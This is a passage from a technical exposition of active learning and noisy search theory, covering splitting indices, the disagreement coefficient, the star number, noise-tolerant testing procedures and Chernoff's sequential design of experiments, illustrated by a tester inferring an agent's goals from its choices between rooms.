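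Suppose the agent approaches only objects within some range of sizes, for which d = 2. If the range may be narrow, we can divide the sizes into 1/ε ranges, each covering a fraction ε of the pool. The goals of approaching only the objects in one of these ranges form a star around "approaches nothing", so ρ is about ε, and the tester may have to try nearly every range.

A wide range is much easier. Suppose the range covers more than 4ε of the pool. The candidates within 4ε of it can differ only near its two ends, in a region that covers at most 16ε of the pool. Any two of these candidates more than ε apart disagree on at least a sixteenth of that region, so testing a random object from the region removes a sixteenth of those pairs on average. Dasgupta concludes that these candidates are (1/32, ε, ε/8)-splittable.

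The tester first has to get that close, using the same method as for arcs on a circle. The tester runs about 1/w random tests to find an object that the agent approaches, then finds the two ends of the range by repeated halving. At ε = 0.1%, the halving takes about 25 tests. The random search takes about five tests if the range covers 20% of the pool and about 200 if it covers 0.5%.

### Rare but informative situations

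*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example in which nearly all of the pool is useless. In the two-room version, there are about a million types (2²⁰), each numbered in binary. For each type, the pool has one situation in which the tester shows that type alone. It also has 20 situations, one for each binary digit, in which half the types are in the room. Those 20 tests identify any type exactly.

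Any two types differ in at least one digit, so some digit separates at least a twentieth of any collection of pairs. This means ρ is at least 1/20, and 541 tests are certain to remove all 550 billion pairs. But τ is only about one in a million. A tester who inspects a thousand situations will probably find only ones that each separate a single type from the rest, and then ρ is close to one in a million too.

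Dasgupta makes the circle example easier in the same way, by adding a trace amount τ of other points, which are divided in half even by lines that cut only a thin slice off the circle. The tester then needs only on the order of log(1/ε) tests, but has to inspect at least on the order of 1/τ situations to find the extra points. This is usually worthwhile when inspecting a situation means looking up predictions in a response table and testing means running the agent.

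A large enough pool can sometimes replace constructed tests entirely. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies rules that give one response when a weighted sum of n features is positive and the other when it is negative. An agent might use such a rule to accept or refuse offers. Its response would depend only on an offer's direction, meaning the proportions between its features.

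Sharma proves that a pool needs only on the order of n log³n · log(n/(εδ)) tests if it meets two conditions. Every flat slice through the origin must have zero probability, and every range of directions, or its mirror image, must have positive probability. If either condition fails, there are pools for which the tester needs on the order of 1/ε tests, while log(1/ε) constructed tests would be enough. Even when both conditions hold, there is no general limit on how many situations the tester may have to inspect. With three or more features, whatever limit is set in advance, some pool that meets both conditions still requires on the order of 1/ε tests.

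### Testing wherever the remaining goals disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a much simpler procedure in 1994, called CAL after their initials. The tester goes through the pool in random order. If all the remaining goals predict the same response to a situation, the tester skips it, because the true goal is among them and so the response is already known. Otherwise the tester runs it and crosses out the goals that predicted a different response from the one observed.

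The cost depends on how quickly the situations worth testing run out. Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* measures this. For a distance r, collect all the goals within r of the true one and find the fraction of situations in which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is

θ = the largest value, over all r above ε, of (that fraction)/r.

For thresholds, goals within r of the true one disagree only in a band of r on either side of the true threshold, so θ = 2. In the example with 100 types, if the agent wants nothing, every goal is within 1% of the true one and every situation has some pair of goals that disagree about it, so θ = 100 when ε is below 1%. The coefficient is at most 1/ε. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) quotes a value of order √d for linear rules in d dimensions whose boundaries pass through the centre of a sphere, with situations spread uniformly over it.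 On a finite pool the tester can count situations, as *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) does in its definition.

CAL needs on the order of θd tests, times logarithmic factors. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contain the main ingredients of the argument. After n situations, run or skipped, every remaining goal is very probably within

r = (4d ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ))/n

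of the true one. The next situation is therefore worth testing with probability at most θr. Since r falls roughly as d/n, adding up these probabilities over the first d/ε or so situations gives θd times logarithms. With the 368 objects and a threshold near the middle, CAL runs about 12 tests on average, compared with nine for halving.

Tosh and Dasgupta call procedures like CAL "mellow" because they test any situation whose response they cannot infer, rather than seeking the most informative one. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, concedes that the approach is sometimes not optimal. In Price and Zhou's example, at least two goals disagree about each situation at the start, so CAL tests whatever comes first. With a million types, it runs about 50,000 single-type tests on average before reaching the first of the 20 useful ones, unless it happens to test the agent's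 own type sooner. The splitting analysis guaranteed that 541 tests would be enough.

Price and Zhou also cite an example from Hanneke's monograph with a tolerance ε. In that example, log(1/ε) tests are enough, but any bound based on the disagreement coefficient is at least of order 1/ε.

### The star number

Both measures depend on the pool. A tester who does not yet know which situations the pool will contain can instead use Hanneke and Yang's *star number*. This is the size s of the largest star set, which consists of a listed goal (the centre), s rival goals and s tests, where each test separates the centre from a different rival and from none of the others in the set.

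An unlucky pool could consist almost entirely of these s tests. Hanneke and Yang show that, in the worst case over all pools and goals, the disagreement coefficient equals s or 1/ε, whichever is smaller, and that the largest value of 1/ρ is the same after rounding. The number of tests needed for the worst pool, when the agent never errs, lies between

max(min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, N)) and min(s, d/ε, sd/log s) · log(1/ε),

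up to constant factors. If s is finite, the cost grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. If s is infinite, it grows like 1/ε, as it does for random tests.

| Candidate goals | d | 1/ρ | θ | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranges, true one covers w > 4ε | 2 | at most 32, once close | 4 or 1/w, whichever is larger | infinite |
| Ranges, true one covers less than ε | 2 | about 1/ε | 1/ε | infinite |
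| A million types with 20 digit tests, exact identification | 20 | at most 20 | about 66,000 | about a million |

Excluding narrow ranges makes the star number, s, finite. If sizes run from 0 to 1 and every range has a width of at least w, then s is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) shows that rules comparing a single feature with a threshold have a star number of twice the number of features.

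A finite star number s also helps a tester who wants a goal that is nearly correct in several settings at once, each with its own pool. With k pools and no errors, *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) gives a number of tests of order s ln(k/ε), up to logarithmic factors, so extra pools add few tests.

The star number can be far too pessimistic for a tester who already has the pool, as the last row of the table shows. Price and Zhou object to this kind of worst case because the situations are part of what the tester is given. The star number is also no longer decisive once the tester can construct situations. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* points out that some classes with an infinite star number then need only logarithmically many tests.

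### What noise adds

The noise rate ν is the fraction of situations in which the agent's response differs from the prediction of the best goal on the list. The tester now wants a goal whose error rate is at most ν + ε. Noise adds a term of order d(ν/ε)² to the number of tests, and no procedure can avoid it.

The square arises because finding out which way a coin with a small bias γ leans takes on the order of 1/γ² flips. Suppose that in a fraction 2ν of situations the agent acts almost at random, giving the response its goal predicts with probability 1/2 + γ, and that it always gives the predicted response elsewhere. A rival goal that predicts the opposite in exactly those situations has an error rate 4νγ higher. If that difference is ε, then γ = ε/(4ν), so telling the two goals apart takes on the order of 1/γ² = 16(ν/ε)² tests in those situations.

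At ν = 10% and ε = 1%, (ν/ε)² is 100. The corresponding term for random testing is of order dν/ε², which is ten times larger here. Choosing tests therefore still reduces the number needed by a factor of about 1/ν, but if the noise rate stays fixed, that number no longer grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

Hanneke and Yang prove an upper bound of order d(ν/ε)² + min(s, d/ε), up to logarithmic factors, if some listed goal predicts the more likely response in every situation. Once the noise rate ν is at least √ε, the first term is at least as large as the second for any star number s. So at a tolerance ε of 1% and a noise rate of 10% or more, the star number hardly affects the bound, and thresholds have little advantage over narrow ranges.

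Repeating a situation from the pool gives no new information, so their procedure divides the situations into groups in which the true goal nearly always predicts the same response. It tests different members of a group until the majority response is clear. If a group takes too many tests, the procedure stops testing it, because a mistake about responses that are close to random reduces accuracy only slightly. When s is finite, the procedure then runs CAL on the majority responses.

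The setting is called *agnostic* when the assumption about the more likely response is dropped. In this setting, Hanneke and Yang's bound multiplies the noise term by the smaller of s and 1/(ν + ε), which cancels the whole advantage over random testing when s is large. Whether this factor was necessary remained an open question for another decade, until *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed it from the leading term. Choosing tests now has a proven advantage over random testing for every class of goals, and the saving in the leading term is again proportional to the noise rate.

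Constructed tests are less useful under noise. For linear rules and normally distributed situations, a tester can find the rarer response without noise by trying extreme situations far from anything in the pool. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that an exponentially small amount of noise can make such situations useless. If p is the share of the rarer response, the number of tests needed becomes of order min(1/p, 1/ε) plus the number of features times logarithmic factors. This is similar to the search for a range, where the first approach took about 1/w attempts.

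### Procedures that tolerate noise

Price and Zhou designed a noise-tolerant procedure that uses close to the fewest tests possible for the given pool. If some procedure needs m* tests, theirs needs on the order of m* log N, with slightly different constants for the noise rate and tolerance. As in the noise-free case, guaranteeing a better factor is NP-hard. Their guarantee requires ε to be at least a constant times ν, which keeps the (ν/ε)² term small.

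Every goal starts with a weight of 1, and a wrong prediction multiplies the weight by e^(−1/5), or about 0.82, but never eliminates the goal. The tester then looks for situations that divide the total weight evenly and picks among them at random. If the choice were predictable, the agent's errors could all fall on the situations the tester was going to run.

The weights can mislead the tester if they concentrate on a group of similar but wrong goals. Price and Zhou illustrate this with three goals and eight situations. The first goal has 90% of the weight, the second nearly all the rest, and the third, which is the best, only a millionth. The tester starts with the last four situations, where the first two goals disagree. The first goal is always right in these and the third is wrong in one, so the best goal can lose weight at first. It recovers only after the second goal's weight has shrunk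 and the tester turns to the other four situations. To ensure this recovery, the procedure halves the weight of any dominant group when it chooses tests. Price and Zhou assume that the tester knows how often each situation occurs and can run any of them, and they leave the case of a limited sample open.

If the response table contains probabilities, no response removes a pair of goals outright, so the splitting index needs a new definition. Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022), in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*, weight the distance between two goals by the probability of the observed response under each goal. A test ρ-splits the remaining uncertainty if it is expected to reduce the average weighted distance by at least a fraction ρ, after a correction for tests whose responses are mostly chance.

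Their upper bound contains a term of order 1/ρ², where Dasgupta's had 1/ρ. They also prove lower bounds. If responses are certain, the tester needs at least 1/(2τ) situations or 1/(2ρ) tests. If responses are nearly certain, the tester needs at least 1/(2τ) situations or 1/(2√ρ) tests. With two possible responses, "nearly certain" means an error rate of at most about 0.3%, so only the upper bound applies to an agent that enters the wrong room one time in ten.

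Both bounds also assume that the outcome of a given test is equally unpredictable under every goal. This holds for an agent that errs equally often whatever it wants. It fails if the agent reliably stays out of the rooms when it wants nothing, but sometimes enters the wrong room when it has another goal.

Tosh and colleagues tested the method on existing data from 2,000 experiments on 100 cancer drugs and 20 cell lines, looking for drugs that are highly toxic to at least one cell line but safe for most. With 10% of the experiments, their method ranked such a drug above an ordinary one 71% of the time, compared with 67% for choosing the most informative experiment and 60% for choosing at random. The tester chooses how to measure the distance between goals, so the measure could also give extra weight to rare, dangerous situations, which have little effect on a plain count of disagreements.

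## Random errors that are independent at each repetition

Generalized binary search is unreliable when the agent goes the wrong way one time in ten, because it never restores an eliminated goal. In the free version of the two-room example, suppose the agent wants A but goes right on Test 1. The tester eliminates A, B, C and D, and the later tests only distinguish among E, F, G and H. They still leave a single goal, so the tester has no reason to suspect a mistake. All three responses are correct with probability 0.9³, so the tester names the wrong goal 27% of the time. With a million goals and twenty tests, the error rate rises to 88%.

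Each trial has probability α of an error, independently of the other trials. Golovin and Krause remark that this model suits measurement error. The examples below use α = 0.1 and an error allowance δ of 1%.

### Repeating each test

The simplest remedy is to run each test R times and accept the majority response. If the search takes n₀ tests without noise, each majority may be wrong with probability at most δ/n₀, which keeps the total risk below δ. Nowak shows that it is enough to take

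R = ln(n₀/δ) / (1/2 − α)², rounded up.

For the three tests of the free version, this gives 36 repetitions each, or 108 trials in all. The formula in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which halves these numbers to 18 and 54.

Both formulas give far more trials than are necessary here. The majority of seven responses is wrong only 0.27% of the time, so repeating each of the three tests seven times, for 21 trials in all, keeps the total risk of error at 0.8%. Five repetitions of each test are too few because the total risk is then 2.5%.

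The tester can also stop repeating a test once four of the seven responses agree, which lowers the average total to 13.3 trials without changing the result. A better rule is to repeat each test until one response leads the other by a fixed margin. Gu and Xu (2023) use this rule for comparisons between two items in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. At α = 0.1, each response shifts the odds by a factor of 9, so a lead of three gives odds of 729 to 1 that the leading response is correct. Reaching that lead takes 3.7 trials on average, or 11.2 for all three tests.

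These calculations assume that the tester knows α. In 2006 Kääriäinen proposed a method that, as Hanneke and Yang describe it, repeats a test until a sequential statistical test settles which response is more likely. The error rate may differ between tests and between goals, as long as it stays a fixed distance below one half. Li and colleagues report that this method turns a noise-free procedure that averages C tests into one that averages on the order of C log C log log C tests. They combine this with their own result on the greedy rule to show that, for equally likely goals, the average number of tests in the noisy search is at most on the order of log N log log N times the best noise-free average.

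Repetition requires some extra tests of this kind even when α is known. A longer search has more chances to go wrong, so each majority has to be more reliable. If n₀ is about log₂ N, the total number of tests grows as log N log log N rather than log N. If the tester can't predict n₀, the formula has to allow for N tests, which raises R from 36 to 42 in the example. Nowak conjectures that no method based on repetition can avoid the extra logarithmic factor.

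### How much a noisy response can reveal

A response with two possible values has at most one bit of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty comes from the noise and would remain even if the tester already knew the goal. This part is the *binary entropy* of α,

h(α) = α log₂(1/α) + (1 − α) log₂(1/(1 − α)).

A response therefore carries at most 1 − h(α) bits about the goal. Identifying one of N equally likely goals takes log₂ N bits, so the tester needs at least about

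log₂ N / (1 − h(α)) trials.

At α = 0.1, a response carries at most 0.531 bits, and the floor for eight goals is 5.65 trials. Accepting a 1% risk of error lowers it to 5.4. If the agent erred four times in ten, the floor would be 103. With an unequal prior, the entropy of the prior replaces log₂ N. For example, if goal A has probability one half and the other seven goals share the rest equally, the floor at α = 0.1 is about 4.5.

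Communication theorists call 1 − h(α) the *capacity* of a noisy line because it limits how fast a message can get through. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) proves a lower bound of this kind for tests with any number of responses, where some errors may be more likely than others.

Repeating tests takes more trials than the minimum because a repeated test mostly confirms what the tester already believes. After the agent has gone left once on Test 1, running Test 1 again yields 0.21 bits, while running Test 2 yields the full 0.53 bits. Once "left" leads by three, another trial of Test 1 would yield less than 0.004 bits.

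Spreading the trials over more splits therefore helps, even if the tester fixes every trial in advance. One set of seven even splits, which includes Tests 1 to 3, puts any two types in different rooms exactly four times. Suppose the tester runs each of these splits twice and two of them a third time, making 16 trials, then names the goal whose predictions were wrong least often. The tester's answer is wrong less than 1% of the time, while majority voting needs 21 trials to reach that error rate.

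### Weights instead of eliminations

Nowak's soft-decision search spreads its trials in this way but chooses each one in the light of the earlier responses. It keeps every goal on the list and gives it a weight:

1. Give each of the N goals a weight of 1/N.
2. For each test, add up the weights of the goals that predict "left" and subtract those of the goals that predict "right". The result is the weighted vote.
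3. Run the test whose weighted vote is closest to zero.
4. Multiply the weight of every goal that predicted the response by 1 − β and every other weight by β, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of trials is complete, then name the goal with the largest weight.

The number β lies between α and one half. Suppose β is 0.25 and the agent goes left on Test 1. The weights of A, B, C and D rise from 12.5% to 18.75% each, and those of the other four fall to 6.25% each. If the tester repeats the test and the agent goes right, all eight return to 12.5%, so the effect of a single error can be reversed.

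Since the weights start equal, the goal with the largest weight is always the one that has mispredicted the fewest responses. β affects only which tests the tester runs.

Bayes' rule would set β equal to α. Nowak uses a larger value because the proof measures progress by the odds against the true goal, which are the total weight of its rivals divided by its own weight. Suppose α = 0.1 and all the rivals predict the opposite response to the true goal. With β = 0.25, a correct response divides the odds by 3 and an error multiplies them by 3, so on average they are multiplied by 0.9/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, the factor is 9 instead of 3, and the average multiplier is 0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. The odds still fall sharply in most searches, but a few searches with many errors keep the average odds from falling. With β below α, the average odds would rise.

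For α = 0.1, β = 0.25 gives the smallest average. In general, the best β satisfies β/(1 − β) = √(α/(1 − α)). When the noise is heavy, this value is close to halfway between α and one half.

### The error bound and the random choice

The rivals rarely all disagree with the true goal, so the odds usually fall more slowly than this, at a rate that depends on how well the tests can divide the weight. Nowak could not prove a rate for the search as listed above, and changed step 3. In the changed step, if two neighbouring tests have weighted votes that lean strongly in opposite directions, the tester picks one of them at random.

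Suppose A has 80% of the weight and B has 5%, and the tester must choose between a layout with A and B on the left and one with only B on the left. The weighted vote is +0.7 for the first layout and −0.9 for the second. The first is closer to even, but if the agent wants B, running it cannot raise B's weight relative to A's, because both goals predict "left". The second layout can, because the two goals predict different sides.

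The same thing happens whenever only one goal's prediction changes between neighbouring tests. A large swing in the vote then means that this goal has a large weight. If it is a rival, it disagrees with the true goal on one of the two tests. If it is the true goal, one of the two tests separates it from at least half the weight of its rivals. The tester doesn't know which test is the useful one, but choosing by coin flip picks it half the time.

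With this change, the probability of naming the wrong goal after n trials is at most

N(1 − λ)ⁿ ≤ N exp(−λn), where

λ = min((1 − c*)/2, 1/4) × (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β).

Here c* is the coherence, which measures how well a mixture of tests balances every goal's responses. The theorem requires a neighbourliness of k = 1. The odds against the true goal start at N − 1, and each trial multiplies their average by at most 1 − λ. The goal with the most weight can be wrong only if these odds are at least 1, and the probability of that is at most their average.

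In the free version, c* is 0, so λ = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. For eight goals, the formula ln(N/δ)/λ gives 67 trials. This is fewer than the 108 from Nowak's formula for repetition, but more than three times the 21 that majority voting actually takes.

The restricted version has k = 2, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Adding a test with both rooms empty lowers k to 1, although the test is useless. With c* = 0.75, the bound is then 134 trials. Majority voting needs nine repetitions of up to seven tests, or at most 63 trials.

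Nowak's variant allows for a true goal that may not be on the list. The tester spends a third of the trials on the soft-decision search, which yields one goal, and a third on randomly drawn situations, then picks the goal that best fits those random situations. The tester uses the last third to compare these two goals in situations where they disagree, and chooses the one with fewer errors. If the true goal is on the list, reaching the guarantee in the free version takes 201 trials instead of 67. If it isn't, the chosen goal's expected error rate is still at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two methods, where n is the total number of trials. At 201 trials, this margin is 12 percentage points.

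### Ordered search

The method of weights and random choices is older than Nowak's theorem. Burnashev and Zigangirov used it in 1974 for ordered search, where every test asks whether the answer lies before or after some point. In the two-room example, the tester would put the first few types in alphabetical order on the left and the rest on the right. Their bound on the average number of trials, as Gu and Xu state it, is

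(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − α)/α)) / (1 − h(α)).

This is 24 trials for eight goals and 56 for a million, where the information floor is 38.

Ben-Or and Hassidim published essentially the same algorithm in 2008, but Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found a mistake in their proof. The proof grouped the responses by each test's position in the order and treated each group as independent coin flips. But the tester chooses later tests based on earlier responses, so the grouping depends on the errors. Dereniowski and colleagues gave a new proof and a bound for a search whose length is fixed in advance. The bound's leading term is log₂ N/(1 − h(α)), the same as the lower bound.

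Gu and Xu found the best possible leading constants, including when δ shrinks as N grows, in which case confirming the answer adds a second term. The first term is (1 − δ) log₂ N/(1 − h(α)). The factor 1 − δ comes from letting the tester, with probability close to δ, run no tests and accept being wrong. Gretta and Price (2023) use the same method in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. At δ = 1% it saves only 1% of the trials, and a tester with one agent to examine would have little reason to use it.

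In 2007 Karp and Kleinberg studied a harder version in which the error rate varies and may be close to one half. For example, an agent that tends to approach objects above a certain size may be almost indifferent to objects near that size, so finding the exact threshold could take an enormous number of trials. Karp and Kleinberg looked only for a point where the probability of approaching is within ε of a chosen value. They proved that on the order of log N/ε² trials are enough for a fixed δ, without the extra log log N factor that comes from repeating each test.

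In practice, repetition is better than either of Gretta and Price's two algorithms. They estimate that the better one improves on repetition by a factor of ln(log₂ N)/31, which exceeds 1 only if N has many billions of digits. They argue that constant factors matter more for tests than for computing time, since faster computers do not make a blood test cheaper.

Their algorithm first runs the ordinary Bayesian search and records every point it visits. A fixed share of these points are good enough answers, so the algorithm sorts the record, takes evenly spaced entries, and runs a slower, more reliable search on those few. In their experiments with ε = 0.1, it used fewer trials than repetition on lists of a thousand or more items. On a list of a billion, repetition used 2.3 times as many trials.

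### How the cost grows with the list

When the tester can split the goals in any way, as in the free version, identifying a goal is the same problem as sending a message over a noisy line to a receiver who reports back each symbol received. Yavas (2026), in *Posterior Matching over Binary-Input Memoryless Symmetric Channels*, quotes a bound for this problem by Antonini and colleagues. Their tester updates the goals' probabilities by Bayes' rule and splits the goals into two groups of almost equal total probability. If one goal has a probability of at least one half, the tester puts it alone in one group. The tester stops when some goal reaches a probability of 1 − δ.

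For eight goals, the bound is an average of 10.9 trials. About 7.1 of these bring the true goal to roughly even odds, 3.75 confirm it, and less than 0.1 allows for setbacks during confirmation. Yavas proves a similar bound that also covers responses on a continuous scale, such as how long an agent hesitates.

The table compares the methods for α = 0.1 and δ = 1%, with every split available. The two rows marked "average" are for searches that can stop early.

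| Trials needed | 8 goals | 1,024 goals | 1,048,576 goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information floor | 5.65 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Nowak's bound for repetition | 108 | 440 | 960 |
| Majority voting, exact calculation | 21 | 90 | 220 |
| Repeating until one response leads, average | 11.2 | 50 | 100 |
| Nowak's bound for soft-decision search | 67 | 116 | 185 |
| Antonini and colleagues' bound, average | 10.9 | 24.4 | 43.3 |

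With eight goals, Nowak's soft-decision bound is no lower than the exact number of trials majority voting needs, so it doesn't help a tester who can calculate that number. With a million goals, the bound is lower. Majority voting needs more repetitions per test as the list grows (seven, then nine, then eleven), while the soft-decision bound rises by about seven trials each time the list doubles, whatever its length.

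Repeating each test only until one response has a sufficient lead takes fewer trials than Nowak's bound, unless the noise-free search needs nearly 600 tests or more. The soft-decision search may well need fewer trials than its bound, but the bound alone is a poor reason to prefer it on a list of ordinary length. The bound by Antonini and colleagues is a much better reason, because it stays within about six trials of the floor and, for a million goals, is less than half the number of trials that repetition takes.

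But Nowak's theorem covers more kinds of test. The bound by Antonini and colleagues requires every split to be available, and the bounds for ordered search require the goals to lie in a line. Nowak's theorem applies, for example, to the 9,902 lines across a circle when the tester may ask about any point in the plane. Identifying one of these lines takes 14 tests without noise. With noise, the soft-decision bound is 139 trials, compared with 154 for majority voting and an average of 70 for repetition with a lead of four.

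A procedure can have the best possible growth rate and still have a guarantee that is useless for a short list. Naghshvar and colleagues proved that the number of trials their rule needs approaches the minimum possible as N grows and δ shrinks, if a test is available for every split of the list. For eight goals, their explicit bound is over 3,300 trials, nearly all of it from one constant. In their simulations with the same kind of tests, the rule needed fewer trials than Nowak's. They caution that a gap between two proven bounds may come from the proofs rather than from a real difference between the procedures.

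### When repetition is unavoidable

On some response tables, no procedure can avoid the extra logarithmic factor. Suppose the agent may want any combination of n types and the tester can show only one type at a time. There are 2ⁿ candidate goals, and without noise n tests identify any of them, which matches the lower bound from counting.

With noisy tests of this kind, finding out whether the agent wants an even or an odd number of types takes on the order of n log n trials, even if the tester accepts a one in three chance of error (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026, *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*). Identifying the whole combination also reveals whether the number is even, so it takes at least as many trials. Each trial tests a single type, and later tests of other types cannot reveal a mistake about that one. The table also fails Nowak's condition badly, since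 any two tests differ on half of the goals.

Determining whether the agent wants anything at all takes only on the order of n trials if the tester can choose each trial based on earlier responses. The tester can then drop a type after a few responses of "stays out" and repeat the test many times only for the few types that the agent seems to want. If the tester must fix all the trials in advance, even this question takes on the order of n log n trials.

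Gu and colleagues prove a general rule that explains part of the difference. If I is the average number of ways to change the answer by adding or removing one type from a random combination, the tester needs at least on the order of I log I trials. For the even-or-odd question, every such change matters, so I equals n. For the question of whether the agent wants anything, I is about 0.02 with ten types, so the rule requires almost no trials.

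With 20 types there are 1,048,576 combinations, the same as the number of goals in the last column of the table. A tester who can show only one type at a time, and who repeats each test until one response leads by four, needs about 100 trials on average. If the tester could split the combinations in any way, 43.3 trials would be enough.

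## Chernoff's procedure: choosing tests by how strongly they separate the goals

Most of the calculations in the last section used a single error rate for every goal and every test, but in many response tables the rate varies between goals or tests. For example, an agent that wants A might go to the right room nine times in ten, while an agent that wants nothing picks a room at random. To choose tests, the tester then needs a measure of how much evidence each one gives for one goal against another.

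### Log-likelihood ratio and KL divergence

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time. Heads is 1.8 times as likely with the biased coin, and tails is 5 times as likely with the fair one. The *log-likelihood ratio* is the natural logarithm of such a factor. Taking logarithms lets us add up the evidence from successive flips. Each heads adds ln 1.8 = 0.59 to the case for bias, and each tails subtracts ln 5 = 1.61.

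If the coin is biased, the case for bias grows by 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 per flip on average. This average is the *KL divergence* of the biased coin from the fair one, measured in nats. For any two sets of response probabilities p and q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible responses y and p is the true set. Swapping p and q changes the result. If the coin is fair, the case for fairness grows by 0.51 per flip, so evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 9 flips for a fair coin and 12.5 for a biased one.

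In the two-room example with 10% errors, a response favours the goals that predicted it by a factor of 9. If two goals predict different responses to a test, its divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.758 nats. If they predict the same response, it is zero. (If a response were possible under one goal and impossible under the other, the divergence could be infinite. The theorems below exclude this case.)

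### The procedure

The statistician Herman Chernoff published the standard procedure in 1959. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, reprinted in 1992) compares the problem to scientific research, where early experiments are tentative and the scientist's view of the theory becomes more definite as data come in. For a list of candidate goals, the procedure is:

1. Add up the log-likelihoods of all the responses so far under each goal. The goal with the highest total is the leader.
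2. Treat the leader as true. For any mix of tests, work out the leader's average divergence from each rival, and find the mix that makes the smallest of these divergences as large as possible.
3. Draw the next test at random from that mix and run it.
4. Stop and name the leader once its total exceeds every rival's by a fixed margin. Otherwise return to step 1.

Step 2 is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Its maximum value is the D in the formula below, and D may differ from one goal to another.

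Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013) write in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* that Chernoff considered two groups of hypotheses and that Bessler extended the procedure to longer lists in 1960. Albert (1961) covered infinite lists in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

Nitinawarat and Veeravalli state a stopping rule for the case where the tester has no choice of test. If the tester stops when the responses are at least T times as likely under the leading goal as under any rival, the probability of error is at most (N − 1)/T, because each of the N − 1 wrong goals has at most a 1/T chance of ever getting that far ahead of the true one. This holds however the tester chooses the tests. With eight goals and an error allowance of 1%, T must be 700, so in the two-room example a lead of three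 responses over every rival (729 to 1) is enough.

In the free version, if A leads, the best test puts A alone in one room and the remaining seven types in the other. This test separates A from every rival at once, so D = 1.758. Showing A in the restricted version gives the same D if the agent also errs 10% of the time there.

Confirming that an agent wants nothing is much slower in the restricted version. Each test separates "wants nothing" from only one of the eight types, so the best mix uses the tests equally often and D falls to 1.758/8 = 0.22. The star is the noiseless version of this case, and ruling out all eight types there took eight tests.

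The best mix is not always obvious. In *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Application to a Visual Search Problem*, Vaidhiyan, Arun and Sundaresan consider a person looking for the odd one out among six pictures. Five show the same image and the sixth shows a different one, but the person does not know in advance which of the two images is the odd one. If each image is equally easy to distinguish from the other, the best mix looks at the suspected odd picture only 3/8 of the time and at each of the others 1/8 of the time. Looking only at the suspected picture would never reveal whether its image was the odd one or the common one.

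Vaidhiyan and colleagues then calculated D for real pairs of images from the firing rates of neurons in macaque monkeys. D correlated at 0.90 with how quickly people found the odd picture. A simpler measure, the total difference in firing rates, had already reached 0.95, so these data do not show that people search by Chernoff's rule.

### Why the cost is about ln(1/δ)/D

Once the true goal leads, each test increases its lead over every rival by at least D on average. For a small error allowance δ, the required lead is roughly ln(1/δ), so reaching it takes about

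ln(1/δ)/D tests.

The tester also runs some tests while a wrong goal leads. The average number of these tests does not grow as δ shrinks, so they become a negligible share of the total.

No procedure can do much better. Suppose a procedure identifies the right goal with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the goal is. With δ = 1%, it returns "A" at least 99% of the time if the agent wants A and at most 1% of the time if the agent wants B. The divergence between its answers in the two cases is therefore at least 4.50 nats, which is the divergence between one flip of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one flip of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Since the answer depends only on the agent's responses, the responses must carry at least that much evidence on average.

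This applies to every rival of A. To get the average evidence against a rival, multiply each test's average number of runs by its divergence and add the results. Dividing the numbers of runs by their total n gives a mix of tests, and no mix has a smallest divergence above D, so the average evidence against at least one rival is at most nD. Hence nD must be at least 4.50, which means at least 2.56 tests when D = 1.758. The formula for the number of tests gives ln(100)/1.758 = 2.62. The ratio of the two figures approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Hsu and Wang use the same kind of argument for their lower bounds in *Tradeoffs among Action Taking Policies Matter in Active Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2024).

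The lower bound is the same for a tester who already suspects A and only has to confirm it. When δ is very small, almost all the tests go towards confirming the answer, so not knowing the goal at the start increases the total by almost nothing in percentage terms.

### When a test leaves some goals unseparated

Chernoff's proof assumes that every test separates every pair of goals, so the true goal takes the lead quickly whichever tests the tester runs. The two-room example violates this assumption because a test with A alone on the left cannot distinguish B from C. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, call the assumption very restrictive for this reason.

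Without it, the tester may learn nothing about some pairs of goals for as long as a particular wrong goal leads. If each pair has a test that separates it, the wrong goal can lead for a very long time but not forever, because the mix of tests chosen for it separates it from every other goal, including the true one. Suppose the list contains A, B and a slightly smaller version of B, and the agent wants A. If B takes the lead by chance, the smaller B is the hardest goal to distinguish from it, so the tester may spend nearly every test comparing the two versions of B, even if those tests give almost no evidence about A.

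Mukherjee, Tripathy and Nowak (2022), in *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression*, measure this loss with a bound that holds at any δ, not only in the limit. They measure a test's strength by the squared difference between the average responses it would get under two goals. Up to constants, and with a third term that vanishes as δ shrinks, the average number of tests is at most

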